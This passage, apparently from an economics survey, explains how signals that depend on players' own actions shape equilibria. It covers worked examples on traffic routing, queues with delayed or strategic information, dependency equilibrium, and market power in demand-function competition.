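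If the customer had to decide before the firm made the product, signals would be useless. The firm would make a shoddy product whatever it learned, and the customer wouldn't buy. Both versions have the same payoffs for each combination of choices and differ only in the order of moves, so an equivalence theorem for games with several stages has to fix the order as well as the payoffs.

Makris and Renou prove such a theorem for a mediator who knows everything that has happened so far, including the players' actions, and makes new recommendations at every stage. Players who have always obeyed must be willing to obey again. The outcomes the mediator can bring about are exactly those that can arise in equilibrium when players receive extra signals of any kind at any stage.

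Signals that respond to players' actions add nothing if players can already see all past actions and chance draws all the states and original signals at the start. The mediator can then give each player a complete plan in advance, including what to do if someone deviates. In the example, the designer has something to reveal because the customer does not know the firm's choice.

Signals in this theorem may report past actions, but they can't help determine what happens next. We can restate an example from Makris and Renou in medical terms. One treatment works half the time and another works a sixth of the time. Suppose a test has two equally likely results. After one result, the first treatment always works and the second never does. After the other, the first never works and the second works a third of the time. These success rates average to the original ones, and a patient who used the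 test to choose a treatment would recover two thirds of the time.

If chance decides whether a treatment works only after the patient has chosen it, a test done before that choice has nothing to detect. An analyst who thinks a test could predict whether the treatment will work has to include the patient's hidden condition in the game as a payoff state. The problem doesn't arise in single-round games, because chance draws the state before the signals are sent.

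### When a player's own choice is evidence

Some philosophers and economists think that players can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even if they move at the same time and receive no signals. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed that each player should judge an action by what the other player is likely to do given that action. In a dependency equilibrium, every action that a player takes with positive probability maximizes the player's expected payoff conditional on taking that action. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) finds that in the prisoner's dilemma, the best of these equilibria for the players is for both to cooperate.

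Suppose that, in the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the two players choose the same action with probability *m*. A player who cooperates then expects 3*m*, and one who defects expects *m* + 4(1 − *m*) = 4 − 3*m*. These are equal when *m* is 2/3. There is therefore a dependency equilibrium in which both players cooperate with probability 1/3, both defect with probability 1/3, and exactly one defects with probability 1/3. Each player expects a payoff of 2.

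If I never defect, the probability of what the other player does "given that I defect" is undefined. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that Spohn's definition therefore treats guaranteed cooperation as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which defection becomes ever rarer. If the rare defections usually happen together, a defector still expects a payoff close to 1, and cooperating is better.

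In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus keep the standard assumption that neither player's choice causes the other's, and drop only the assumption that the choices are statistically independent. Spohn traces the dependence to earlier dealings between the players, which act as a common cause of both choices. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends dependency equilibrium to games with private information and to players who have never had any contact.

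A correlated equilibrium can also link the players' choices, but it assumes that the link breaks when a player deviates. A player who defects in these three models expects quite different results:

| | What the other player does if I defect | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals sent in advance, telling both to cooperate | Cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Signals that react, with a random order | Cooperates half the time | 3 | 2.5 |
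| Dependency equilibrium in which both cooperate | Defects | 3 | 1 |

When signals react to actions, a defection causes the other player to defect if it comes first. In a dependency equilibrium, it is only evidence of what the other player is doing, not a cause. Aumann's and Spohn's views differ on whether that evidence should affect a player's choice. On Aumann's view, the other player has either cooperated or defected, and defecting earns 1 more in both cases. On Spohn's view, a player who expects both to choose alike should compare the 3 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection.

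### Information that players choose and pay for

Players may also choose what to find out. For example, a newspaper informs only the people who buy it, so its signal depends on an action. In the investment example with a single firm, full information is worth 0.275, so the firm would pay 0.1 for a report that revealed the state of the market. An analyst who assumed that the firm's information didn't depend on its actions would think the firm was wasting the 0.1.

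*Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) studies games in which every player secretly chooses what to learn before acting. Learning nothing takes no effort, and more informative signals always take more. The signals therefore depend on the players' incentives, but they still arrive before the players act and don't respond to the actions.

The outcomes that can arise under some such costs are the Bayes correlated equilibria that also satisfy separation. Separation means that if two recommendations leave a player with different beliefs, no single action is a best response to both. If one were, the player could take it after either recommendation and save the cost of telling them apart.

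The government's best rule for the single firm fails this test. A firm told to invest just breaks even, so it would be equally happy to stay out, and a firm told to stay out wants to do so. The advice never earns the firm anything, so the firm wouldn't pay even a small amount for it. If the government recommends investing in 54% of bad markets instead of 55%, the advice is worth 0.005 to the firm and the outcome satisfies separation.

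Denti and Ravid prove that, for almost all payoffs, any Bayes correlated equilibrium can be adjusted, by as little as we like, to satisfy both conditions. So an analyst who sees only what people do usually can't tell whether they paid for their information.

But it can make a large difference to their payoffs. Suppose two investors each choose between projects A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each investor gets 2 if both choose the better project, 1 if both choose the worse one, and 0 if they choose differently. If information is free, the worst Bayes correlated equilibrium gives each an expected payoff of 0.6.

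If the two investors have to pay for information, each could end up with as little as 0.5. This happens if both always choose the worse project, which earns each of them 1 before that cost. An investor who knew nothing and always chose A would match the other half the time and earn 0.5, so each would be willing to pay up to 0.5 for information.

Whether players already have their information or buy it can change what a cautious planner should do. Denti and Ravid consider investors deciding whether to attack a distressed financial institution, and a planner who wants to protect them from the worst possible outcome. She may choose to strengthen the institution if she thinks the investors already have their information. If she thinks they buy it, she never does, because strengthening the institution does not help them in the worst case.

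## Signals about traffic flow

Drivers who hear a traffic report choose their routes in response, and those choices determine how busy the roads become. Iwase, Tadokoro and Fukuda (2017) use this point to criticize Bayes correlated equilibrium in *Self-Fulfilling Signal of an Endogenous State in Network Congestion Games*. They accept that the concept can manage externalities, but object that it treats a signal as exogenous information. Traffic flow is endogenous, meaning that the players' own choices produce it.

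Recent work on route recommendations still fits their description. Hu and Ferguson consider signals about outside conditions such as weather and earlier accidents. In Ambrogio and colleagues' model, a planner observes the random state of the network and sends messages, and the flow is the equilibrium that follows.

### How a report can make itself false

Suppose the travel time on each of two roads equals the share of drivers using it. This morning, all drivers learn from a traffic report that road 1 carried 60% of them yesterday. If they all take road 2 because it was quieter, each trip takes 1 instead of the ½ it would take with an even split. If they respond the same way to tomorrow's report, they will all take road 1.

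Traffic engineers call this oscillation. Iwase and colleagues cite studies that observed it on real roads. They call the sender an "inadvertent liar" because its report was accurate when it measured the traffic but became wrong when drivers acted on it.

### A report that comes true

Iwase and colleagues look for a traffic report that remains accurate after drivers have responded to it, which they call a self-fulfilling signal. Their simplest example has two routes and 81 drivers. Each driver has a normally distributed belief about *ω*, the share of drivers on route 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The means of these beliefs are normally distributed across drivers, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so most drivers expect route 1 to be quieter.

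The published cost function appears to have its signs reversed. It gives route 1 a cost of 1 − 2*ω* and route 2 a cost of 2*ω* − 1, so the busier route has the lower cost, although Iwase and colleagues write that the majority should have the higher cost. With these costs, only about 16% of drivers would use route 1, because drivers who expected it to be quiet would avoid it. With the signs swapped, every driver whose expected *ω* is below ½ takes route 1. That is 84% of drivers, close to the 85% that Iwase and colleagues report for the case without a signal. The calculations below therefore use 2*ω* − 1 for route 1 and 1 − 2*ω* for route 2.

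The sender promises each driver a private message equal to *ω*, the share of drivers who take route 1, plus random noise with standard deviation *s*. But *ω* isn't known when the messages go out, because the drivers haven't chosen their routes yet. So the sender picks a number *m* and draws the messages from a normal distribution centered on *m*. The promise holds only if the share of drivers who then take route 1 is *m*.

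A driver who trusts the promise combines the message with their own prior belief. The message gets the weight *w* = 0.04/(0.04 + *s*²), where 0.04 is the variance of the driver's belief, and the prior mean gets the weight 1 − *w*. The drivers' new estimates have an average of *wm* + 0.3(1 − *w*). They vary because the messages are noisy and the priors differ, and their standard deviation *d* satisfies *d*² = *w*²*s*² + 0.04(1 − *w*)². The share of drivers whose estimate is below ½, and who therefore take route 1, is

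*g*(*m*) = *F*((½ − 0.3(1 − *w*) − *wm*)/*d*),

where *F* is the standard normal distribution function. The signal is self-fulfilling if *g*(*m*) = *m*.

When *s* is 0.22, *w* is about 0.45. A report centred on 0.3 would lead 91% of drivers to take route 1, and a report centred on 0.8 would lead 43% to take it. Since *g* falls steadily as *m* rises, exactly one number between these produces itself, and it is about 0.63. Iwase and colleagues calculate 0.62, and 63% of the drivers take route 1 in their simulation. (Their printed equation for this example also leaves out a constant. Taken literally, it would give 0.14.)

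The signal lowers the drivers' average cost, (2*ω* − 1)², from 0.49 to 0.07. Iwase and colleagues prove that a self-fulfilling signal always exists for networks with many roads. In these networks, *g* is a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set of flows to itself, and any such map has a fixed point.

### Repeating the report

A sender who doesn't know the drivers' beliefs can't calculate *g*. Iwase and colleagues suggest centring each day's messages on the previous day's flow, so that each day's share of drivers on route 1 is *g* of the previous day's share. In their model, new drivers with the same prior beliefs replace the old ones every day.

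If yesterday's share was slightly above the self-fulfilling one, today's will be below it, and the gap is multiplied by the slope of *g*. The gap shrinks from day to day if the slope is between −1 and 1. Otherwise it grows. Precise messages make the slope steeper because drivers give them more weight and so react more alike. The table shows what the formula gives when the sender's first report is 0.3:

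| Standard deviation of the noise | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Iwase and colleagues simulated both cases. The flow oscillated when the noise was 0.13 and settled when it was 0.29. They report that it settled at 0.62 again, but the formula gives about 0.68, because drivers rely more on their mistaken priors when the messages are noisier.

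The paper's formula for the least noise that guarantees convergence gives 0.2, but it treats each driver's remaining doubt about the flow as if it made drivers' choices more varied. If drivers compare expected costs, as the model assumes, the threshold is about 0.24. One simulated case has noise below both thresholds, and the other has noise above both.

The same method works on a larger network with 46 road segments, 172 drivers, 14 pairs of starting points and destinations, and five routes for each pair. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes replaces the single slope. With the more precise signal it is 2.2, so a small error in the report more than doubles each round, and the traffic oscillates. Multiplying the variance of the noise by nine lowers the eigenvalue to 0.65, and the traffic quickly settles. The total cost is then lower than with no signal, and close to the cost in the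 equilibrium where drivers know the flow. With the more precise signal, the total cost is higher than with no signal.

### Does the criticism hold?

Under a Bayes correlated equilibrium, the designer knows what flow her recommendations will produce, because she chooses them so that drivers will follow them. In the accident example, she sends 75% of drivers to route A when it is clear and 25% after an accident. A driver who hears "A" can expect A to carry 70% of drivers on average (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), and a driver who hears "B" can expect B to carry 50%. The designer could add these forecasts to the recommendations. They would be correct on average, and nobody would change route, because drivers could already work them out from the recommendations.

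Iwase and colleagues' one-shot signal is also exogenous in the sense Bayes correlated equilibrium requires. The sender draws the messages around *m* before anyone chooses a route, so a driver who takes the other route doesn't change anyone's message.

The two approaches differ in what drivers believe. When 63% of drivers take route 1, it costs 0.26 and route 2 costs −0.26. A driver who fully believed the report would switch to route 2. Most drivers don't switch because they give more than half the weight to a wrong prior belief. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, players have a common prior and correctly understand how signals and actions are related.

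The example has no payoff state, and each route gets worse as it gets busier, so by the earlier uniqueness result, every obedient scheme puts half the drivers on each route. A flow of 0.63 is therefore not a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Drivers with accurate beliefs would have an average cost of 0 without any signal, so the signal only partly corrects a mistake in drivers' beliefs, which the framework assumes are accurate.

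Iwase and colleagues defend the assumption that beliefs stay fixed with two examples. First-time weekend visitors have no chance to learn a place's traffic. Weekday commuters see only part of the network and, once the signals start, never see traffic without them. Still, a commuter who kept finding route 1 crowded would have reason to stop expecting it to be quiet. Iwase and colleagues call the assumption radical and leave learning for future work.

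The criticism is stronger for the repeated version, where yesterday's choices determine today's report. A Bayes correlated equilibrium can still describe any single day, because yesterday's flow is already fixed when the drivers hear about it. But it takes as given the probabilities of whatever the players are unsure about, so an analyst can't use it to work out how often a road will have been crowded the day before, or whether the traffic will settle down.

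### Noisy reports of past congestion

Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2014), in *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control*, also add noise to reports of past traffic. In their model, a central agent tells every driver the previous period's cost on each of two routes, adding separate random errors for each driver that average to zero. Each driver takes the route with the lower reported cost.

In their running example, when a share *x* of drivers use a route, route A costs 1.2 + *x* and route B costs 1 + 1/(22(1.08 − *x*)), which rises steeply as B fills up. Suppose the reports are exact and everyone is on B, which then costs 1.57. An empty A would cost 1.2, so everyone moves to A, which then costs 2.2. An empty B would cost 1.04, so everyone moves back. The table compares this with noisier reports. The noise is the standard deviation of the error in the difference between the two reported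 costs. The figures are for very many drivers.

| | Share on A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reports | alternates between 0 and 1 | 1.88 |
| Noise of 0.5 | settles at 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Extremely noisy reports | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| Wardrop equilibrium | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Lowest possible cost | 0.2 | 1.21 |

A moderate amount of noise stops the oscillation and lowers the average cost below that of the Wardrop equilibrium. The improvement comes from some drivers mistakenly taking A when it is the more costly route. When 26% of drivers are on A, A costs 1.46 and B costs 1.13, so anyone on A would gain by switching. Mareček and colleagues assume that drivers act on the signal alone. They argue that drivers have few other sources of information, know that the reports are truthful, and may face rapidly changing conditions. A driver who knew the usual costs would ignore the report and take B, so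 the scheme fails the obedience condition.

Navigation apps update their reports continuously instead of once a day. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2026) models this with several parallel routes. Cars enter at a constant rate *λ*, and drivers choose a route based on the displayed travel times, which depend on the current number of cars on each route. The drivers' responsiveness *η* measures how strongly they react to differences between these times. On an uncongested route, the rate at which cars leave rises by at least *μ* for each additional unit of density.

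Garjani and colleagues prove that the traffic has at most one uncongested equilibrium, and returns to it after small disturbances, if no displayed time changes by more than

2*μ*/(*λη*)

for each unit of density. The more responsive the drivers are, the less the display may react to the traffic.

In the five-route example, *μ* is 2 and *λ* is 1, so the limit is 0.2 when *η* is 20. True travel times change far more than that. Showing drivers the true times can make them crowd onto the route that is fastest when empty, and once *η* reaches about 7.94, that route becomes congested in equilibrium.

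Garjani and colleagues design a display that keeps every route uncongested. It always shows a time of 6 for the fastest route, although the actual time on that route in equilibrium is about 3.8. They chose it from a range of displays that balance total travel time against accuracy differently. The times on a perfectly efficient display can differ so much from what drivers experience that they may stop trusting it. Requiring some accuracy barely increases total travel time, but requiring more makes trips longer.

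### What drivers remember

Drivers' own memories can also link past traffic to present choices. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (Alqithami, 2026) assumes that each driver remembers only a few routes and that a navigation app may suggest others. The routes a driver remembers depend on the routes they took, which depended on congestion. An equilibrium is a traffic flow that creates memories that lead drivers to reproduce the same flow.

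Forgetting a route can have the same effect as a toll. In the earlier example, the travel time on route A equals the share of drivers on it, the travel time on route B is always 1, and everyone takes A. If half the drivers have forgotten A, they take B, and the average travel time falls from 1 to its minimum of ¾. Recommendations could not achieve this reduction.

In one version of the model, drivers remember only their last route and tend to prefer shorter trips but do not always choose the shortest one. Here the app can produce any flow that uses all the routes by choosing how often to suggest each one.

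Alqithami also proves that for any network with at least two routes, there are road costs that give drivers who remember more routes a higher average cost. This class of networks is broader than in Acemoglu and colleagues' paradox because their theorem concerns only the drivers who learn about new roads, while Alqithami counts all drivers.

### Delayed queue lengths

Hospitals and theme parks often publish waiting times that are out of date. Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, give the example of a Florida hospital whose website at 4:04 pm showed a 12-minute wait measured at 3:44 pm. They study two queues. Customers arrive at a total rate *λ*, and each stays for an average time of 1/*μ*. They see how long both queues were some time Δ ago and tend to join the one that was shorter.

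Let *v*(*t*) be the difference between the two queue lengths at time *t*. When the queues are nearly equal, the difference changes at the rate

−(*λ*/2)*v*(*t* − Δ) − *μv*(*t*).

The first term comes from new customers, who correct the imbalance they see on the display, even if it has since disappeared. The second term comes from customers leaving, which always reduces the current imbalance. With a short delay, the queues even out. With a long one, customers keep joining a queue after it has stopped being the shorter one, and the two queues take turns being too long. The change happens at a delay of

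2 arccos(−2*μ*/*λ*)/√(*λ*² − 4*μ*²).

If customers stay for an hour on average and ten arrive per hour, the critical delay is about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. In Pender and colleagues' simulations with these rates, the queues settle when the delay is 0.34 hours and oscillate when it is 0.4 hours. With twenty arrivals an hour, the critical delay is about ten minutes, so a display 20 minutes late would make the queues oscillate. If *λ* is less than 2*μ*, the formula has no solution and the queues even out however late the information is.

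Many hospitals publish their average waiting time over the last four hours. Pender and colleagues show that moving averages can also cause oscillations, and cite a study by Dong and colleagues that found such oscillations in American hospitals. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) considers a display that also shows how fast each queue is growing or shrinking. This changes the critical delay, and the oscillations become smaller if customers give the rate of change the right weight.

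### Customers who understand the queue

In these models of delayed or noisy reports, people react to a number without considering how it was produced. In joint work with Krishnamurthy Iyer, Lingenbrink (2019, *Information Design in Service Systems and Online Markets*) studies customers who do consider this. Customers arrive at random at a single queue that they cannot see. The provider can see it and commits in advance to a rule for what to tell each arriving customer, who then joins or leaves for good.

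Customers don't know how many people are already in the queue. That number depends on what earlier customers did, and therefore on what the provider told them. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms in Unobservable Queues with Strategic Customers* identifies this as the difficulty that static problems do not have, since the provider's choice of signals changes customers' beliefs before they hear any signal.

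Suppose a provider serves customers at an average rate of 1 and they arrive at the rate *λ*. Let *π*ₙ be the long-run probability that *n* people are in the system, *j*ₙ the probability that a customer who arrives at such a moment hears "join", and *h*(*n*) that customer's payoff from joining. Leaving pays 0. Customers obey if

Σ *π*ₙ *j*ₙ *h*(*n*) ≥ 0 and Σ *π*ₙ (1 − *j*ₙ) *h*(*n*) ≤ 0.

These are ordinary obedience conditions, except that *π* replaces the common prior and depends on the recommendations. In the long run, the queue must grow from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it shrinks back, so *π*ₙ₊₁ = *λπ*ₙ *j*ₙ. Substituting *π*ₙ₊₁/*λ* for *π*ₙ *j*ₙ makes both conditions linear in *π*, so the provider can find the best rule by linear programming over the long-run probabilities.

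A customer who ignores the advice and joins changes the advice later customers hear, because the queue is longer when they arrive. This doesn't affect the customer's own payoff, since the provider serves people in the order they arrive. The obedience conditions can therefore use the same probabilities for joining and leaving, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma with a random order of moves, where a player cared about how the other would respond.

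For example, suppose *λ* is 1 and a free service is worth 2.5 to each customer, minus 1 for each unit of time in the system. With *n* people ahead, a customer expects to spend *n* + 1 units there, so *h*(*n*) = 1.5 − *n*. Joining is worth 1.5 if the system is empty and 0.5 if one person is there, but it leaves the customer worse off if there are more.

| What customers learn | Chance that the system is empty | Share who join | Average payoff per arriving customer |
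|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The exact number of people | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Recommendations that bring in the most customers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Recommendations that are best for customers | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The provider attracts the most customers by saying "join" whenever fewer than four people are in the system. A customer who hears "join" thinks the system is equally likely to hold 0, 1, 2 or 3 people, and just breaks even on average by joining. Lingenbrink proves that a cut-off of this kind always maximises the provider's revenue at a fixed price, although the provider may need to randomise when the number of people is exactly at the cut-off. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms in Unobservable Queues* calls this strategic concealment, because customers who hear "join" don't learn how long the queue is.

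This rule makes the externality worse. Customers who join make later arrivals wait, but they consider only their own wait. If they know exactly how many people are in the system, they join more often than is best for the group. The group's average payoff would be highest, at 0.75, if people joined only when the system was empty. The provider can't achieve this by recommending it, because a customer told to leave would know that exactly one person was there and would join.

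A provider who cares about the customers can do better than full information by hiding some of it. She says "join" if the system is empty, "leave" if it has two people, and chooses between the two signals at random if it has one. A customer who hears "leave" then thinks the system is equally likely to have one or two people, expects a payoff of 0 from joining, and is willing to leave. As many people join as when customers learn nothing, but they join when the system is emptier, and their average payoff is 0.7 instead of 0.

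*Information Design for Congested Social Services* (2020) uses the same kind of obedience conditions for a social service whose users differ in how much they need it. The provider looks at the current queue length and recommends that users with one level of need join or leave.

If the provider can also choose the price, recommendations can replace prices that change with the length of the queue. Suppose the service is worth 4.5 instead of 2.5. With prices that customers can see, the provider earns the most by charging 3.5 when the system is empty, 2.5 when one person is there, and more than anyone would pay otherwise. These three situations are equally likely, so the provider earns (3.5 + 2.5)/3 = 2 per arriving customer.

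The provider can earn the same 2 by always charging 3 and recommending "join" if fewer than two people are there. A customer who hears "join" expects the service to be worth exactly 3 after waiting. If customers could see the queue, a single fixed price would earn at most 1.75. Lingenbrink proves that the best fixed price with the best recommendations always earns as much as the best changing prices. When customers are all alike, both schemes also maximize the combined benefit to customers and provider, because the provider collects all of it and so takes every customer's waiting time into account.

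## Prices as signals that the players' own actions produce

Like the length of a queue, a market price carries information about what other people know and want, and it changes when they act. But firms often have to choose how much to produce before they know the price, and then their signals are exogenous, as Bayes correlated equilibrium assumes. That case is the easiest baseline for measuring the effect of seeing a price.

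### Firms that choose output before they know the price

Bergemann and Morris (2013) study games in which a player's best action depends in a straight line on two forecasts:

*a*ᵢ = *k* + *s*Eᵢ[*θ*] + *r*Eᵢ[*A*].

Here Eᵢ is player *i*'s expectation, *θ* is the payoff state and *A* is the average action of very many players. The number *r* is negative if actions crowd each other out and positive if they encourage each other, and it must be below 1.

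Suppose many small firms make the same product, which sells at a price of 10 + *θ* − 4*A*. The demand state *θ* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Producing *a* units costs *a*²/2, so each firm's best output equals the price it expects. This gives *k* = 10, *s* = 1 and *r* = −4. Each firm's output lowers the price that all the others receive, and no firm takes this into account.

As with the two investors, no information structure can change the average action. Averaging both sides of the formula gives E[*a*] = *k* + *s*E[*θ*] + *r*E[*a*], and therefore

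E[*a*] = (*k* + *s*E[*θ*])/(1 − *r*).

The firms always produce 2 units on average. A firm with no information earns 2. If the firms could agree to produce (10 + *θ*)/9 each, or 1.11 on average, they would earn 5.61.

Signals can still change how much output varies. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of a player's action, *σ*_θ that of the state, *c* the correlation between a player's action and the state, and *ρ* the correlation between two players' actions. Multiply the best-response formula by the action's distance from its mean and average the result:

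*σ*² = *scσσ*_θ + *rρσ*².

The last term contains *ρσ*² because that is how strongly one player's action varies with the average action. Dividing by *σ* and rearranging gives

*σ* = *scσ*_θ/(1 − *rρ*).

The average action has a standard deviation of √*ρ* × *σ*, so its correlation with the state is *c*/√*ρ*. No correlation can exceed 1, which adds the restriction that *c*² is at most *ρ*. Bergemann and Morris prove that any *c* and *ρ* satisfying this are possible if *c* has the same sign as *s*. One private and one public signal, both normally distributed, are enough to produce them.

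*Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (2024) notes that the formulas for the mean and standard deviation hold even if the state and signals are not normally distributed, as long as payoffs are quadratic. According to *LQG Information Design* (2023), a designer whose objective is quadratic in the state and the actions does no worse by using only normal signals.

### The most volatile information

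With *r* = −4, the standard deviation of a firm's output is *σ* = *c*/(1 + 4*ρ*). It rises with *c*, the output's correlation with demand, and falls with *ρ*, its correlation with other firms' output, so it is largest when *c*² = *ρ*. Then *σ* = √*ρ*/(1 + 4*ρ*), which reaches its maximum at *ρ* = ¼ and *c* = ½.

Firms behave this way if each has a private signal equal to *θ* plus its own random error with variance 3. A firm that sees *x* then estimates demand at *x*/4 and produces 2 + *x*/8.

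| What firms know about demand | *c* | *ρ* | Standard deviation of a firm's output | Standard deviation of average output | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A public signal with an error variance of 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Private signals with an error variance of 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

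Firms with noisy private signals respond more strongly to their information because they know other firms have seen different signals. Their errors average out, so total output varies less than under full information, although each firm's output varies more.

The last column follows from the best-response formula. A firm whose output *a* equals the price it expects earns E[*a*²]/2 on average. The mean of *a* never changes, so profit can rise only if the variance of *a* rises. The information that makes *a* vary most is therefore the most profitable, but it raises profit only from 2 to 2.031. The firms lose far more than this gain by producing too much on average.

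These results bear on whether competing firms should pool information through a trade association. Clarke showed in 1983 that firms facing the same uncertain demand would never want to share information, and later studies found that firms with rising costs might want to share all of it. Bergemann and Morris note that in all these studies the association sent every firm the same report.

Suppose each firm has a private signal with an error variance of 10. Its profit rises by 0.024 if the firms share nothing and by 0.02 if they share everything. If the association instead gives each firm the pooled estimate with a separate random error added, the gain can reach 0.031. When the variance of the firms' own errors is below 3, their outputs are already too closely correlated, and they earn the most by sharing nothing.

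The same formulas imply a limit on what an economist can learn from data. If firms produce 2 + *x*/8, they may have *r* = −4 and *s* = 1, so that each produces less when it expects the others to produce more. But firms with *k* = 2, *s* = ½ and *r* = 0, which do not respond to each other, would produce the same amounts with the same signals. Bergemann and Morris prove that any *r* below 1 fits any observed means, variances and correlations of actions and states. The economist has to know something about the firms' information to determine even the sign of *r*.

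### What happens when the firms can see the price

If the firms could see the price before choosing their output, each would produce an amount equal to it. Average output would then also equal the price, so 10 + *θ* − 4*A* = *A*, which gives *A* = (10 + *θ*)/5. This is the full-information outcome, and it would occur whatever signals the firms had. The outcomes in the other three rows of the table would no longer be possible.

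In *Information and Market Power in Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2014) describe the outcomes that can arise when there are very many players and everyone sees the price. These are the Bayes correlated equilibria in which every player also knows the average action, so seeing the price can only shrink the set of possible outcomes.

With few players, the price also becomes an action-contingent signal. A large buyer who takes more of a good pushes up its price, and the others see the higher price and change their own purchases. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2021), in *Information, market power, and price volatility*, study this in a model of treasury auctions and electricity markets called demand-function competition:

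1. Each buyer receives private signals about what the good is worth.
2. Each buyer submits a schedule stating how much they will buy at every possible price.
3. An auctioneer finds the price at which the quantity supplied equals the total demanded.
4. Everyone buys the amount on their schedule at that price.

Suppose there are two buyers, and the sellers supply a total of *Q* units at a price of 2*Q*. Buyer *i*, who values the good at *θ*ᵢ, gains *θ*ᵢ*q* − *pq* − *q*²/2 by buying *q* units at price *p*. If the other buyer's schedule cuts purchases by *m* units whenever the price rises by 1, one extra unit for buyer *i* raises the price by some amount *λ*. The other buyer then takes *mλ* fewer units, so *λ* = 2(1 − *mλ*), or

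*λ* = 2/(1 + 2*m*).

Buyer *i* stops buying when the value of one more unit, *θ*ᵢ − *q*, equals the price plus the extra that this unit adds to the cost of the others, *λq*. So *q* = (*θ*ᵢ − *p*)/(1 + *λ*). If *θ̄* is the average of the two values, it follows that the price is

*p* = 4*θ̄*/(5 + *λ*).

In the formula for *q*, *λ* accounts for the other buyer's response to a deviation, which the obedience inequality omits. When buyers don't know their own values exactly, *θ*ᵢ in the formula becomes buyer *i*'s best estimate of their value, given their signals and the price.

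The price is an action-contingent signal only if we treat the quantities as the actions. Because the buyers submit their schedules at the same time, we can instead treat a whole schedule as one action. The private signals are then exogenous again, and the price is part of the rules. A schedule resembles the complete plan that a mediator can give each player at the start of a game with several stages.

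### How information sets market power

Bergemann and colleagues measure market power by the gap between what one more unit is worth to a buyer and its price, as a share of the price. In the example, this averages *λ*/4. It is 0 if buyers take the price as given, and ½ if each buyer buys the same amount whatever the price.

Suppose both buyers know both values. They can then work out the final price in advance, so a buyer can change their schedule at other prices without affecting their own payoff. Many slopes are therefore equally good for the buyer who chooses them, although each gives the other buyer a different price impact. Any *λ* of at least −½ can arise in equilibrium.

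Private information removes this freedom because a buyer who is unsure of the price has to care about the whole schedule. Suppose buyer *i* sees only one combination of *θ*ᵢ and *θ̄*. The buyer can work out *θ̄* from the price, and then *θ*ᵢ from the signal. The table shows the results on a day when both buyers value the good at 9.

| Each buyer's signal | Units each buyer cuts when the price rises by 1 | Price impact *λ* | Price | Buyers' total gain | Sellers' gain |
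|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *θ*ᵢ + 7.4*θ̄* | 9.5 | 0.1 | 7.06 | 3.74 | 12.46 |
| *θ*ᵢ | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 6.75 | 9 |
| *θ*ᵢ − 0.57*θ̄* | 0 | 2 | 5.14 | 8.27 | 6.61 |
| Close to *θ*ᵢ − *θ̄* | about −0.25 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| *θ*ᵢ − 1.54*θ̄* | −0.42 | 13 | 2 | 6.75 | 1 |

In the first row, a buyer who sees a higher price than expected concludes that *θ̄* is high. For a given signal, a high *θ̄* means the buyer's own value is low, so the buyer cuts back sharply. If one buyer takes an extra unit, the other gives up nearly as much, so the price barely moves and both buyers act almost as if they could not affect the price.

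In the fourth row, the signal tells each buyer how they differ from the average but almost nothing about the average itself. A high price is then good news about the value of the good, so buyers purchase more as the price rises. A buyer who takes an extra unit leads the other to take more too, which pushes the price up further, and so each of them holds back. (If the signal were exactly *θ*ᵢ − *θ̄*, every price would clear the market, so this row is a limit.)

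The buyers impose an externality on each other because each one's purchases raise the price the other pays. In the fourth row, they limit their purchases exactly as much as a single buyer making both purchases would. *Information and Market Power* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2017) describes this as each buyer fully taking the externality into account. This requires no tax or agreement, and no exogenous signal could have achieved it in the firms' market.

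The sellers lose from this, however. If the supply curve reflects their costs, all three people together gain 13 in the fourth row and 16.2 in the first. Market power also distorts trade between buyers with different values. On a day when one buyer values the good at 12 and the other at 6, their average gain is highest when *λ* is 1, at 6.75 each, compared with 6.12 when *λ* is 4.

The uncertainty behind these results can be as small as we like. Bergemann and colleagues split each buyer's value into a large part that everyone knows and a tiny part. The buyers' signals mix up only the tiny parts, as in the table. A buyer already knows how the large parts will affect the price, so the buyer attributes any surprise in the price to the tiny ones. Each equilibrium that is possible when the buyers know everything can then be made the only equilibrium by adding this small uncertainty.

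So an analyst who knows that there are two buyers, or two hundred, and that they are very well informed still cannot predict how much market power they have. Klemperer and Meyer reached the opposite conclusion in 1989. They found that a little uncertainty, whatever its form, leaves only one equilibrium, which in the example would be the one with *λ* = 1. But in their model, people know their own values and have nothing to learn from the price.

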